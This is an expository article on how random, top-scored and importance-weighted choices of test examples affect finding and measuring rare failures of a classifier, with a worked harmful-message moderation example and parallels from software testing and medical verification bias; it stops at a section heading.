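# How the choice of test examples affects whether rare failures of a classifier are found

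## Rare failures, their triggers, and three ways to choose test examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung and those that do not. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and give each category a score. A moderation classifier might give each message a harm score between 0 and 1, and the platform blocks any message that scores above a threshold. A false positive is a harmless message that gets blocked, and a false negative is a harmful one that gets through.

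Both are failures, meaning inputs on which the classifier's output is wrong by the standard the audit applies. An audit here is any organised check of where a classifier fails and how often. The standard is usually human judgement. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, counted a failure wherever a code classifier's output differed from a domain expert's label. Checking code for security holes takes a specialist's time, and an auditor can pay for only a limited amount of it.

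Inputs, by contrast, are plentiful. The pool is the large stock of unlabelled inputs from which an auditor draws test examples, and the budget is the number of labels the auditor can afford. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) uses this setup, with a budget far smaller than the pool and correct labels that exist but are unknown until requested. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) count only labels towards the cost of an audit, because running the classifier costs so little by comparison. An auditor can therefore compute a score for every input in the pool, but must choose a few for a person to examine.

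### Triggers

Some failures are scattered, such as those on a blurred image or an ambiguous joke. Others share a trigger, which is a property of inputs that makes failure likely. Someone may have planted the trigger, for example by adding altered examples to the training data so that the classifier fails on inputs containing a certain phrase. More often, the trigger arises unintentionally during training.

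Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, define an "error attribute" by comparing error rates within one class. Among all the X-rays that truly show a given condition, an attribute is an error attribute if the error rate differs greatly between those with the attribute and those without it. Restricting the comparison to one class keeps the auditor from mistaking a feature of the disease for one associated with the classifier's errors.

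They also built such attributes into classifiers on purpose, copying three ways they arise naturally, without an attacker. For a collapsed-lung classifier, they chose training images in which tubes and other supporting devices went together with healthy lungs (a correlation of 0.7), so that a device in the picture became misleading evidence. For an enlarged-heart classifier, they limited side views to 2% of the positive training examples. In the third case, they flipped 30% of the positive labels on frontal views. A classifier with any of these defects can still do well on average if the affected group is small.

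### A pool of a million messages

In the running example, a classifier screens messages for harm, and an auditor has a pool of 1,000,000 messages. Exactly 100 of them are harmful messages with a trigger, perhaps an odd spelling, that makes the classifier give them a low harm score, so all 100 are false negatives. The auditor can get human labels for 1,000 messages, or one in every thousand.

A second signal, such as reports from recipients, works independently of the classifier's harm score. It flags 10,000 messages, including 80 of the 100 failures. The other 20 failures are among the 990,000 unflagged messages. The auditor can see the flags but doesn't know the trigger, the total number of failures, or how many are in each group.

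### What the test set is for

An auditor in this position might want any of three things: to expose at least one failure, to estimate how often failures occur, or to identify the trigger. Engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars draw a similar line between the first two. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates falsification, which is the search for any input that breaks a safety requirement, from the estimation of failure probability. (It adds a search for the single most likely failure.)

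Exposure is the most modest aim. One harmful message that the classifier missed proves that the defect exists, and that may be enough to hold back a release. The relevant measure is the detection probability, the chance that the test set contains at least one failure of the kind in question. But an exposed failure can be unrepresentative of the rest. Falsification methods tend to converge on one failure, typically the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

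An auditor who estimates a failure rate has to say what it is a fraction of. A hundred failures in a million messages is 0.01%, which would barely affect the classifier's accuracy. But the same hundred could be a large fraction of the harmful messages, if harmful messages are rare. Marchant and Rubinstein emphasize this difference. Recall, the fraction of positive inputs that a classifier catches, is far harder to estimate than accuracy from randomly chosen labels, because most of the labels go to negative inputs, which don't affect recall.

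Auditors who already know some of a system's faults can ask how likely the next input is to reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate this probability in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Under one of their definitions, a failure is new if the fixes already in place would not deal with it. The developer keeps testing until an upper bound on the probability falls below a tolerance they have chosen. Repeats of the same false negative reveal no new kind of failure, though they still count towards an ordinary failure rate.

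To identify a trigger, an auditor needs to compare failures with successes. Liu and colleagues take a cluster of misclassified X-rays and a reference group of correctly classified X-rays of the same class, then look for words in the attached reports and records that carry more weight in the first group than in the second. For the collapsed-lung classifier, the method found "tube" and "line", which are close to the planted trigger. For the classifier with flipped labels, it found "portable". In practice that word indicates a frontal X-ray, but a person had to make that connection.

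However, the test conditions favored the method. Images from the failing group made up 20% of each test set, while the corresponding share in the message pool was 0.01%. With flipped labels, even 20% was a small share, and every version of the method improved when it rose to 30%. An auditor who has found only two failures among a thousand messages has very few examples to compare.

A test set that serves one of these aims well may serve another badly. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight ways of choosing images to label. DeepEST, the scheme designed to find misclassified images, exposed the most in seven of nine comparisons, but its accuracy estimates were among the worst. Asgari and colleagues describe the two goals as "complementary but often conflicting", though the statistical sampling schemes in their own experiments on code showed no systematic trade-off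 between them.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues the opposite, that an auditor who concentrates on estimation will also expose failures, because learning how failures are distributed requires finding some. This is true of methods that steer towards failures as they run, but not of estimation in general. Testing a thousand random messages can produce an estimated failure rate of zero without exposing any failures.

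### Building the set

Random selection gives every input in the pool the same chance of being chosen. Testers draw as many inputs as the budget allows and have people label them. The estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of labels. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it would average out to the pool's true rate, but a single estimate can be far from it. In a pool of a million, allowing the same input to be drawn twice makes almost no difference. It matters much more whether the pool resembles the traffic the classifier will receive in use, and random selection does not ensure that it does.

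To build a top-scored set, the auditor chooses a score, computes it for every input in the pool, and labels inputs from the highest score down until the budget runs out. A common choice is DeepGini, which measures how uncertain the classifier is. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities the classifier gives to each category. With two categories, an even split scores 0.5 and a 99-to-1 split scores about 0.02. *AdaStop* (2026) uses DeepGini to select the most uncertain input left in the pool, obtains its label, and updates an estimate of the current fault rate. It repeats this until the estimated rate is too low to justify another label. A harmful message that the classifier confidently passes as harmless would rank near the bottom under DeepGini.

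A top-activating set is also chosen by ranking, but the score is an activation, the number that shows how strongly one internal unit of a neural network responds to an input. Researchers use these sets to work out what a unit, or neuron, responds to. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, OpenAI researchers working on automatic neuron descriptions in 2023 ran a language model over 50,000 examples and wrote each neuron's description from the top 20. Random examples worked less well for writing descriptions, and they also made descriptions hard to check because most neurons activate rarely. However, the top 20 don't show what the neuron does at middling activation levels. Similarly, the failure rate among the top examples in any ranking is not the failure rate of the whole pool.

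An importance-weighted set tries to favour suspicious inputs without losing the link to the pool:

1. Give every input a probability of selection, higher where failure seems likelier, and never zero for an input that might fail. These probabilities form the proposal distribution.
2. Draw inputs according to them, and keep a record of the probability each one had.
3. Have people label the draws.
4. Multiply each result by its weight, which is the input's probability under the target distribution (for a pool, usually equal chances for all) divided by its probability under the proposal.
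5. Average the weighted results.

An input that is ten times as likely to be selected as under ordinary sampling therefore counts a tenth as much. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* applies this idea to outputs so rare that ordinary sampling would almost never produce one. The simplest scheme in *DeepSample* sets each input's selection probability to its score divided by the sum of all scores. Marchant and Rubinstein select inputs in batches and update the proposal distribution after each batch, using the labels collected so far. The estimate is still correct on average over repeated audits, but how much it varies between audits depends on how well the proposal distribution matches the real failures.

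Two hybrid methods are common. A mixture takes some test examples from the top of a ranking and the rest at random, and tallies the two parts separately. Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups called strata, often by score, draws at random from each, and combines their failure rates, weighting each by the size of its stratum.

### Finding a trigger and measuring it

Suppose the auditor has ten failures and checks 500 properties, such as words, lengths, languages and times of day, to see which ones the failures share. Suppose also that each property occurs in 10% of all messages and is unrelated to failure or to the other properties. A given property will still appear in four or more of the ten failures about 1.3% of the time, by chance. The auditor should therefore expect about six such properties among the 500, and each will seem to multiply the failure rate by four or more. In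 a new batch of failures, each would appear in only about 10% of them.

Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this circular analysis, or double dipping. The researcher uses the data to choose what to test and then runs the test on the same data, so the choice biases the result. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that a ban on ever using data twice is too broad. It quotes a narrower condition from earlier work: the inference is invalid if, when there is no real effect, the test result still depends on the selection criterion. An auditor who picks a property because it is common among certain failures, and then reports how common it is among those same failures, meets that condition.

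The remedy is a held-out set, examples used neither to train the classifier nor to form the hypothesis. Training examples are also of little use because deep networks fit them almost perfectly, so mistakes on them carry little information about mistakes elsewhere, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out. Under the strict procedure in *The Generic Holdout* (2018), researchers split the data at random and set one part aside. They can explore the other part in any way. Once they have a definite hypothesis, they test it once on the part set aside and look only at whether it passes, not at the p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect).

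For the message classifier, this means writing down the suspected trigger, searching the unread part of the pool for messages that contain it, and labelling a random selection of those alongside harmful messages that don't contain it. These labels count toward the same 1,000.

Holding data back also helps little if the auditor uses it to test a long list of suspected triggers. Re-testing every hypothesis on a second set is only equivalent to using a stricter threshold, according to *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016). A property with no effect passes two independent tests at the 5% level one time in 400, so an auditor who runs both tests on 400 such properties should expect to find one false trigger.

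## Theory: what random and top-scored samples can reveal

### Random sets

Let p be the fraction of the pool on which the classifier fails in the way the auditor cares about. A single random draw misses these failures with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of finding at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The pool of a million messages contains 100 failures, so p is 0.0001. A random sample of 1,000 messages has a 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%, chance of including at least one failure. With 10,000 messages the chance is 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 30,000, thirty times the labeling budget of 1,000.

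When an auditor tests n randomly chosen examples and finds no failures, the usual way to estimate how high the failure rate could still be is the rule of three, which puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval at about 3/n. This limit is the failure rate p at which a sample of n examples would contain no failures only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, so Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, put the number of successful tests needed for 99% confidence in a failure rate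 below one in a million at about 4.6 million.

If 1,000 labeled examples contain no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in the pool. This bound is valid but thirty times the true number.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using it in later decisions just to be cautious, since a platform that did so would plan for 3,000 missed messages when there are 100. The article proposes a Bayesian approach instead. The auditor starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what they believe about the rate before testing, and updates it with the results. When the data contain no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. If the auditor treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the expected rate after 1,000 clean labels is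 about 0.1%. Under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who claim no prior knowledge, it is about 0.05%. The article therefore favours priors based on real information, which for a message classifier might mean the records of similar classifiers.

Measuring the failure rate p takes far more labels than exposing a failure. The estimate from n random draws has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) apply to traffic situations such as near-misses in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*. The typical error, as a fraction of p, is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in the sample. To get within 10%, the auditor needs about 100 failures. Rao, Maulik and colleagues (2020) calculate in *A Machine-Learning-Based Importance Sampling Method to Compute Rare Event Probabilities* that this would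 take two years of computing for an event with a probability of one in a thousand, if each simulation takes ten minutes.

For the message pool it means a million draws, or half a million if the auditor never draws the same message twice. With only 1,000 draws, the estimate can't be close to the true rate, because it is 0% if the sample has no failures and at least 0.1%, ten times the true rate, if it has any.

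### Wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that the human labels are correct. Suppose instead that labellers get 1% of messages wrong, and the classifier's only mistakes are the 100 failures. In a random thousand messages, the auditor should expect 0.1 real failures and about 10 false alarms, where the classifier was right and the labeller was wrong. Only about one apparent failure in a hundred is real, so the estimated failure rate is about 1%, a hundred times too high. The rule of three doesn't help, because it applies only to samples with no apparent failures, which almost never occur here.

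Having a second person label ten messages takes little work. If the second labeller's mistakes are independent of the first's, the expected number of false alarms falls to about 0.1, the same as the expected number of real failures. A third labeller would remove nearly all of those false alarms. But two people may well misread the same sarcastic message in the same way. An odd spelling that fools the classifier might also fool a labeller, who would then record a real failure as a success.

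Hamlet and Taylor thought that random testing on the necessary scale was impractical without an "oracle", a mechanical way to judge each output. In one of their examples, a program encodes and then decodes data, so its output should match its input. There is no such mechanical check for whether a message is harmful.

### Many rare triggers

Suppose the classifier has 200 triggers instead of one, and each causes failures on 10 messages. There are 2,000 failures in total, 0.2% of the pool, and a random sample of 1,000 messages will contain two on average. The chance of finding at least one failure is 86%, but the chance of finding any particular trigger is only about 1%. The auditor will typically see two failures with different triggers, and fixing both triggers lowers the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.198%.

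The unseen mass is the total probability of failures whose triggers haven't appeared in the sample. Li and colleagues estimate a quantity of this kind, the probability that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure. A classic way to estimate the unseen mass is the Good–Turing method, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It relies on the triggers that have appeared exactly once.

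Suppose trigger j causes failures on a fraction p_j of the pool. The chance that it stays unseen through n random draws is (1 − p_j)^n, so the expected unseen mass, meaning the sum of p_j over unseen triggers, is the sum of p_j(1 − p_j)^n over all triggers. After one more draw, the expected number of triggers seen exactly once is the sum of (n + 1)p_j(1 − p_j)^n. The two sums differ only by the factor n + 1, so the number of triggers seen exactly once, divided by the number of draws, is on average a good estimate of the unseen mass.

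In the example, two failures with different triggers give an estimate of 2/1,000, or 0.2%, which is very close to the true value. If both failures had shared a trigger, the estimate would have been zero. It would also be zero in most audits of the original pool, because a random sample of 1,000 usually contains no failures and so misses the pool's one trigger. When a sample contains no failures, the rule of three's 0.3% is a safer figure.

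Good–Turing also requires the auditor to decide which failures share a trigger. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, describe a similar difficulty with software "faults". In practice, engineers define a fault by the change that fixes it, but two engineers can fix the same failure with different changes, which may also fix different sets of other failures.

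### Top-scored sets

When an auditor labels every input above some cut-off score, the failure rate above the cut-off is no longer an estimate. Apart from labelling errors, the auditor knows it exactly. Inputs below the cut-off had no chance of selection. The overall failure rate is:

(share above the cut-off × failure rate above it) + (share below × failure rate below it)

With 1,000 labels and a million messages, 0.1% of the messages are labeled and 99.9% are not. The auditor has no data on the failure rate among the unlabeled messages, so the labels are consistent with almost any overall rate. Reweighting the results can't fix this, because weights apply only to labeled messages and the rest had no chance of being selected.

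Suppose the auditor reviews the thousand messages to which the classifier gives the highest harm scores. If the platform blocks all of them, any mistakes among them are false positives. The 100 failures in the example are false negatives with low harm scores, so the set contains none of them. The auditor might find thirty harmless messages in the set and get the impression that the classifier is too strict.

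Starting from the bottom of the ranking is unlikely to help. If most of the million messages are harmless, most have low scores, so the 100 would reach the bottom thousand only if the trigger pushed their scores below nearly all the others.

Reports from recipients are a much better score for this purpose. If the auditor ranks flagged messages above unflagged ones and breaks ties at random, all 1,000 labels go to flagged messages, of which 0.8% are failures. The auditor can expect to find eight failures, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9%. But this rate is eighty times the overall rate, and the auditor learns nothing from these labels about the failure rate among the 990,000 unflagged messages.

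### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers call this verification bias. To evaluate a diagnostic test, they compare its results with those of a definitive examination, such as a biopsy. This examination is often expensive or invasive, so doctors reserve it mainly for patients who test positive. Begg and Greenes (1983) warned that leaving out the unexamined patients can seriously bias the evaluation, and developed a correction.

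In *Verification Bias*, Alonzo (2014) gives an example with 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease. Doctors examine everyone who tests positive. The table shows what they would find if they also examined everyone who tests negative, and what they find if they examine only one in ten of those who test negative.

| | Test positive, all examined | Test negative, all examined | Test negative, one in ten examined |
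|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 81 |

The test's true sensitivity (the medical term for recall) is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Among the people the doctors examined, it appears to be 80 out of 82, or 98%. The specificity, the fraction of healthy people who test negative, is 90% but appears to be 47%. If the doctors examined nobody who tested negative, the sensitivity would appear to be 100%, however many cases the test had missed. An auditor who labels only messages with high harm scores has the same problem.

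Among people who test positive, the share with the disease is 47% in both versions, because doctors examined everyone who tested positive. Similarly, a top-scored set can show how often the classifier is right about the messages it ranks highest.

Begg and Greenes's correction uses the few people who tested negative and were examined by doctors. Of those 83 people, two (2.4%) had the disease. At that rate, the test missed 20 cases among all 830 people who tested negative, which brings the sensitivity back to 80%. The method assumes that, among people with the same test result, the sick were no more likely to be examined than the healthy.

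Alonzo also describes a study of 487 patients who went to an emergency room with chest pain and received an ultrasound stress test of the heart. Only 78 had the definitive examination, including 62.5% of those who tested positive and 6.9% of those who tested negative. The correction lowered the sensitivity from 74% to 24%. But if doctors had chosen to examine the negatives who looked ill for other reasons, 24% would be too low. An approach by Kosinski and Barnhart drops the assumption and allows for every possible state of health among the unexamined patients, which gives a sensitivity anywhere from 10% to 83%.

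Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity can depend on a few patients. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 400 of 500 patients have a normal scan and 40 of those 400 have a biopsy anyway. If five of the 40 have cancer, the corrected sensitivity is 57%. It is 77% if two do, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. Cronin and Vickers also examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Doctors had found no missed cases among the women they examined, and Cronin and Vickers calculated that one missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. Statisticians, including Arifin and Yusof (2025), are still working on corrections.

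The message auditor would have the same problem. Suppose the classifier correctly blocks 900 harmful messages, which the auditor knows, and misses only the 100 failures, so its recall is 90%. The auditor labels a random thousand of the messages that the classifier let through. About nine times in ten, the sample contains no failures and the estimated recall is 100%. If it contains one, the auditor has to infer that the classifier missed about 1,000 harmful messages, and the estimate drops to 47%. No possible result gives an estimate near 90%.

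### The dispute among software testers

Software engineers have long argued over whether to test programs on random inputs or on inputs chosen to cover particular possibilities. Many favoured partition testing, in which the tester divides the possible inputs into groups, for example by program feature or by part of the code, and tries one or more from each. This seems obviously better than picking inputs at random.

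In 1984, Duran and Ntafos published simulations comparing random testing with partition testing, which divides the inputs into groups and tests each group. Each group had a 2% chance that nearly all its inputs would cause failures and a 98% chance that less than 5% of them would. With 25 groups and one test in each, partition testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure than 25 random tests. Running 32 random tests instead would make up the difference, and might well take less work than defining the groups.

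Hamlet and Taylor found this result so counterintuitive that they tried a wider range of assumptions, but they got much the same answer. The message pool shows why. If it is divided into 1,000 equal groups and one message from each is labelled, the most favourable case is that all 100 failures fall into the same group, where they make up a tenth of the messages. The chance of finding one is then 10%, compared with 9.5% for 1,000 random messages. Dividing the pool makes a substantial difference only when the number of groups approaches 1/p, which here is 10,000. With that many groups, the failures could fill a single group, and one label per group would then be certain to find one, compared with a 63% chance for 10,000 random labels.

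*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) compares partition testing with random testing mathematically. Partition testing can be better, equal or worse, depending on where the failures are and how the tester distributes the tests. Partition testing does worse when the failures are in a group that gets less than its share of the tests. For example, an auditor who uses 900 of 1,000 labels on very long messages will do badly if the trigger only occurs in short ones.

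Chen and Yu (1994) proved that partition testing is always at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if the number of tests in each group is proportional to the group's size. The proof relies on the fact that a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean. But the gain is small when failures are rare. Flagged messages are 1% of the pool, so they get 10 of the 1,000 labels, and the detection probability rises only from 9.52% to 9.55%.

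Hamlet and Taylor's main finding was that partition testing has a large advantage over random testing only when the tester gives much more than their share of tests to the groups where failures are most likely. When they changed the simulation so that failures were concentrated in groups that random tests seldom reached, random testing fell from 90% as effective as partition testing to 77%. Whether each group was uniform, with all its inputs failing or all succeeding, mattered much less. They proposed "suspicion testing", which focuses on the parts of a program most likely to fail, such as those written by the least experienced programmer, changed late in the project, or considered worrying by someone on the team. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, judged partition testing more favourably and disputed some of the earlier claims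 about its inefficiency.

The dispute extends beyond finding failures, because testers also use a clean result as evidence that a program is reliable. Hamlet and Taylor thought random testing was the only valid standard for such evidence. In their example, a tester tries one input in each of 100 groups and sees no failures. Even if these tests are as good as random ones, the tester can be confident only that the program fails less than about one time in 25. Grouping the inputs well doesn't make up for the small number of tests. The tester also can't count earlier tests that exposed faults since repaired, because there is no reason to expect those inputs to reveal anything further.

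Hamlet returned to the question in 1998 with Frankl and two other colleagues. They argued that testers who intend to repair a program should compare methods by how often the program fails afterwards, rather than by the chance of finding a failure. In their simplest case, all the failures have one cause, and finding any one of them leads to a complete repair. Let q be the chance that a random test hits a failure and d the chance that a targeted test does. After T tests, the expected failure rate is q(1 − q)^T with random testing and q(1 − d)^T with targeted testing, so targeted testing is better whenever d is greater than q.

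For the message classifier, q is 0.0001. If the auditor draws only from flagged messages, d is 0.008, so targeting would still be better even if labeling a flagged message cost up to about 80 times as much as labeling a randomly drawn one. If the auditor takes the messages with the highest harm scores, d is zero. A complete repair would also fix the 20 unflagged failures, because they share the trigger.

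*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* notes that an automated tool can produce more effective tests by analyzing a program more thoroughly, but that this takes longer.

The comparison gets harder when there are several causes. Suppose recipients' reports lead the auditor to dozens of triggers that each affect one message in a million, while a trigger that affects 100 in a million goes unreported. The auditor will fix every failure they find, but the failure rate will hardly change. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

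They also constructed a case with the opposite result. A program has one major cause of failure, which affects one use in 1,000, and 19 minor ones, which affect one in 10,000 each. The targeted tests are good at finding the major cause but bad at finding the others. After 400 tests, random testing is more likely to have found a failure (69% against 64%), but targeted testing leaves the program with a lower expected failure rate (0.226% against 0.250%). The expected failure rates are equal after about 1,300 tests. After 10,000, the rate is 0.07% with random testing and 0.19% with targeted testing, because the targeted tests have still found almost none of the minor causes. They admit that the case is contrived and the early advantage small. They think the number of failures found is more likely to mislead testers who aim at suspected faults than testers who choose at random.

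Frankl and colleagues see targeted testing as the only realistic way to find the remaining failures in programs that almost never fail, though it may miss them or find only trivial ones. Even if it succeeds, the tester can't show how reliable the program has become without running an infeasible number of random tests.

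## Theory: importance-weighted samples and how they are built

Importance sampling uses the same labels to find failures and to estimate the failure rate of the whole pool. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the method's use for estimating small probabilities to nuclear shielding calculations around 1950.

### The estimator and its variance

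Let p(x) be the probability of message x under the target distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution. Every message in the pool counts equally, so p(x) is one in a million for each one. The failure rate P is the sum of p(x) over all the failures, which here is 0.0001.

With n labelled draws, the estimate is the average of n values: p(x)/q(x) for each failure and zero for each success.

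The weighted estimate is unbiased because q(x) cancels out. A single draw produces message x with probability q(x) and, if x is a failure, contributes p(x)/q(x). The product is p(x), whatever q(x) was, so the sum over all failures is P. This fails only where q(x) is zero, because such a message is never drawn and its p(x) is missing from the sum. If the auditor draws only from flagged messages, the weighted estimate will average 80 failures instead of 100, however many messages are labeled. Giving zero probability to messages that the classifier gets right would be harmless, but the auditor doesn't know which those are.

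The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [the sum over failures of p(x)²/q(x), minus P²]

If q equals p, this becomes P(1 − P)/n, the variance for random sampling. Otherwise, the variance depends on the value of q(x) at each failure. A failure that the proposal makes very unlikely adds a large term to the sum, even if the proposal is well chosen for all the others.

The ideal proposal minimizes that sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of p(x)²/q(x) multiplied by the sum of q(x) is at least the square of the sum of p(x), with all three sums taken over the failures. The q(x) add up to at most 1, so the sum of p(x)²/q(x) is at least P². It equals P² when q(x) = p(x)/P for every failure and zero for everything else. The variance is then zero because every draw is a failure with a weight of exactly P, so a single label gives the exact failure rate.

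For the message pool, the ideal proposal would pick one of the 100 failures at random. This requires a list of the failures, and an auditor who had that list would not need to sample. The ideal proposal would be perfect both for finding a failure and for measuring the failure rate, so any conflict between the two aims must come from not knowing where the failures are.

A more realistic auditor has a guide, an easy-to-compute score that gives some indication of where failures are likely. Suppose the guide gives the true chance r(x) that message x is a failure. By the same argument, the best proposal for measuring the failure rate is then proportional to p(x) times the square root of r(x). A message that is 400 times as likely to be a failure as another with the same p(x) should be only 20 times as likely to be selected. The simplest scheme in *DeepSample* selects in proportion to the score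 itself, so it would favour suspicious inputs more strongly than this if its score were the chance of failure.

### Splitting a thousand labels

Suppose the auditor labels 500 of the 10,000 flagged messages and 500 of the 990,000 others, choosing at random within each group. Each labeled message then represents 20 messages if it was flagged and 1,980 if it was not. If the auditor finds *a* failures among the flagged messages and *b* among the others, the estimated number of failures in the pool is 20*a* + 1,980*b*.

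The chance that none of the 500 flagged messages in the sample is a failure is 0.992^500, or 1.8%. The unflagged messages in the sample have a 99% chance of containing no failures, so they barely change this. The sample therefore has about a 98% chance of including at least one failure, compared with 9.5% for 1,000 random messages.

The estimate improves much less. It is right on average, since a averages 4 and b averages 0.0101, which gives 80 + 20 = 100. Its variance has two parts:

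- flagged: 20² × 500 × 0.008 × 0.992 ≈ 1,600
- unflagged: 1,980² × 500 × 20/990,000 ≈ 39,600

The total variance is about 41,200, so the standard deviation is about 203. In a random sample of 1,000 messages, each failure found stands for 1,000 failures, so the variance is 1,000² × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 100,000 and the standard deviation is 316. The weighted sample's detection probability is ten times that of the random sample, but its typical error is about a third smaller and is still about twice the number being estimated.

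Almost all the remaining variance comes from the 20 unflagged failures. In 99 audits out of 100, the sample includes none of them and the estimate is around 80, but in the other audit it includes one, which adds 1,980 to the estimate. Even if the auditor labelled all 10,000 flagged messages, the estimate would still have a standard deviation of 199 because only 500 unflagged messages are labelled.

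The best way to split labels between strata for measuring the failure rate is the Neyman allocation. Let N be the number of examples in a stratum, n the number that are labeled, and s the standard deviation of a single result, which is √(r(1 − r)) for a failure rate r. The stratum adds N²s²/n to the variance of the estimated total number of failures. One more label lowers this by about N²s²/n², so moving labels between strata stops helping when N²s²/n² is the same in all of them. This means n should be proportional to N × s.

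N × s is 10,000 × 0.0891 = 891 for flagged messages and 990,000 × 0.0045, or about 4,450, for unflagged ones. The auditor should therefore label 167 flagged messages and 833 unflagged ones, even though only one in 50,000 unflagged messages is a failure. A flagged message is then about 20 times as likely to be selected as an unflagged one, consistent with the square-root rule.

| Flagged / unflagged labels | Chance of finding a failure | Standard deviation of the estimated total (true total 100) |
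|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 9.5% | 316 |
| 167 / 833 | 74% | 169 |
| 500 / 500 | 98% | 203 |
| 900 / 100 | 99.9% | 446 |
| 1,000 / 0 | over 99.9% | no unbiased estimate (average 80) |

Beyond 167 labels for flagged examples, each additional one makes the auditor more likely to find a failure but makes the estimate worse. With 900, the estimate is worse than one from a purely random sample, because a single unflagged failure would count as 9,900 failures.

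Even the best split gives an estimate far too imprecise to use. The auditor would need about 285,000 labels, compared with a million random draws, to bring the standard deviation down to 10, or 10% of the true total. Improving the guide would help more than adjusting the split. If recipients had reported 99 of the 100 failures instead of 80, the Neyman allocation would give a standard deviation of about 63 with 1,000 labels.

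The allocation also depends on failure rates that the auditor doesn't know. The usual solution is to estimate them from a pilot sample, but 100 pilot labels on unflagged messages have only a 0.2% chance of including a failure. The estimate of s for that stratum would almost certainly be zero, and an auditor who followed the formula would give it no further labels. It is safer to assume a small positive rate for any stratum with no failures in the pilot.

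### Mixing in random draws

Most guides give a continuous score, such as the disagreement between two classifiers, instead of a flag. The auditor can turn this score into a proposal by selecting inputs in proportion to it or to its square root. This is risky when some failures get scores near zero, because they are rarely selected and any that are selected have enormous weights.

A 1983 simulation textbook described importance sampling as risky in problems with many variables, because there was no practical protection against a badly chosen proposal. Hesterberg proposed the defensive mixture as protection, which takes a share λ of the draws from the target distribution and the rest from the proposal based on the guide. Every input has a selection probability of at least λ × p(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. The variance is therefore at most about 1/λ times that of ordinary random sampling,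 however bad the guide is.

Suppose half the message auditor's draws come from the whole pool and half from the flagged messages. An unflagged message is half as likely to be selected as under random sampling, so its weight is 2, the maximum. A flagged message can be selected from either group, so it is 50.5 times as likely to be selected as under random sampling, and its weight is about 0.02. This weight must account for both ways of selecting the message, regardless of which one produced the draw. The standard deviation of the estimated total is 204, almost the same as with the even split.

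Hesterberg generally used a λ between 0.1 and 0.5, with larger values when the guide might not match the failures well. In the message pool, a λ of 0.1 would raise the standard deviation to about 448, which is again worse than random sampling. The best value is about 0.84, well above his usual range, because the guide misses a fifth of the failures. The mixture limits the damage from a poor guide, but the auditor still has to judge how poorly the guide might match the failures to choose λ.

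A mixture can have more than two parts. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, suggests one part for each known way of failing, and cites an analysis of an electrical grid with around 5,000 ways of failing. A message auditor might have one part for reported messages, another for odd spellings and another for languages that were rare in the training data. Messages with a trigger that nobody has thought of are covered only by the share of the sample drawn at random.

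Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, build an importance-weighted sample for a car that brakes to avoid hitting the one in front. They start from a set of speeds and distances that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but simulate a car that manages only 3. They train a statistical model to predict where crashes occur. They usually run the next simulation near the model's predicted border between safe and unsafe conditions, and sometimes at a random point. They then enclose the predicted crash region in a simple geometric shape, sample uniformly from inside it, and mix in draws from the full set.

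The gap between their upper limit on the crash rate and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for a standard limit based on ordinary draws. But a simulator labels each of their examples, which makes thousands of draws practical. Their crashes also lie in one compact region that a shape can enclose, whereas messages that share an odd spelling may have little else in common and so may not form such a region.

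### Effective sample size and normalised weights

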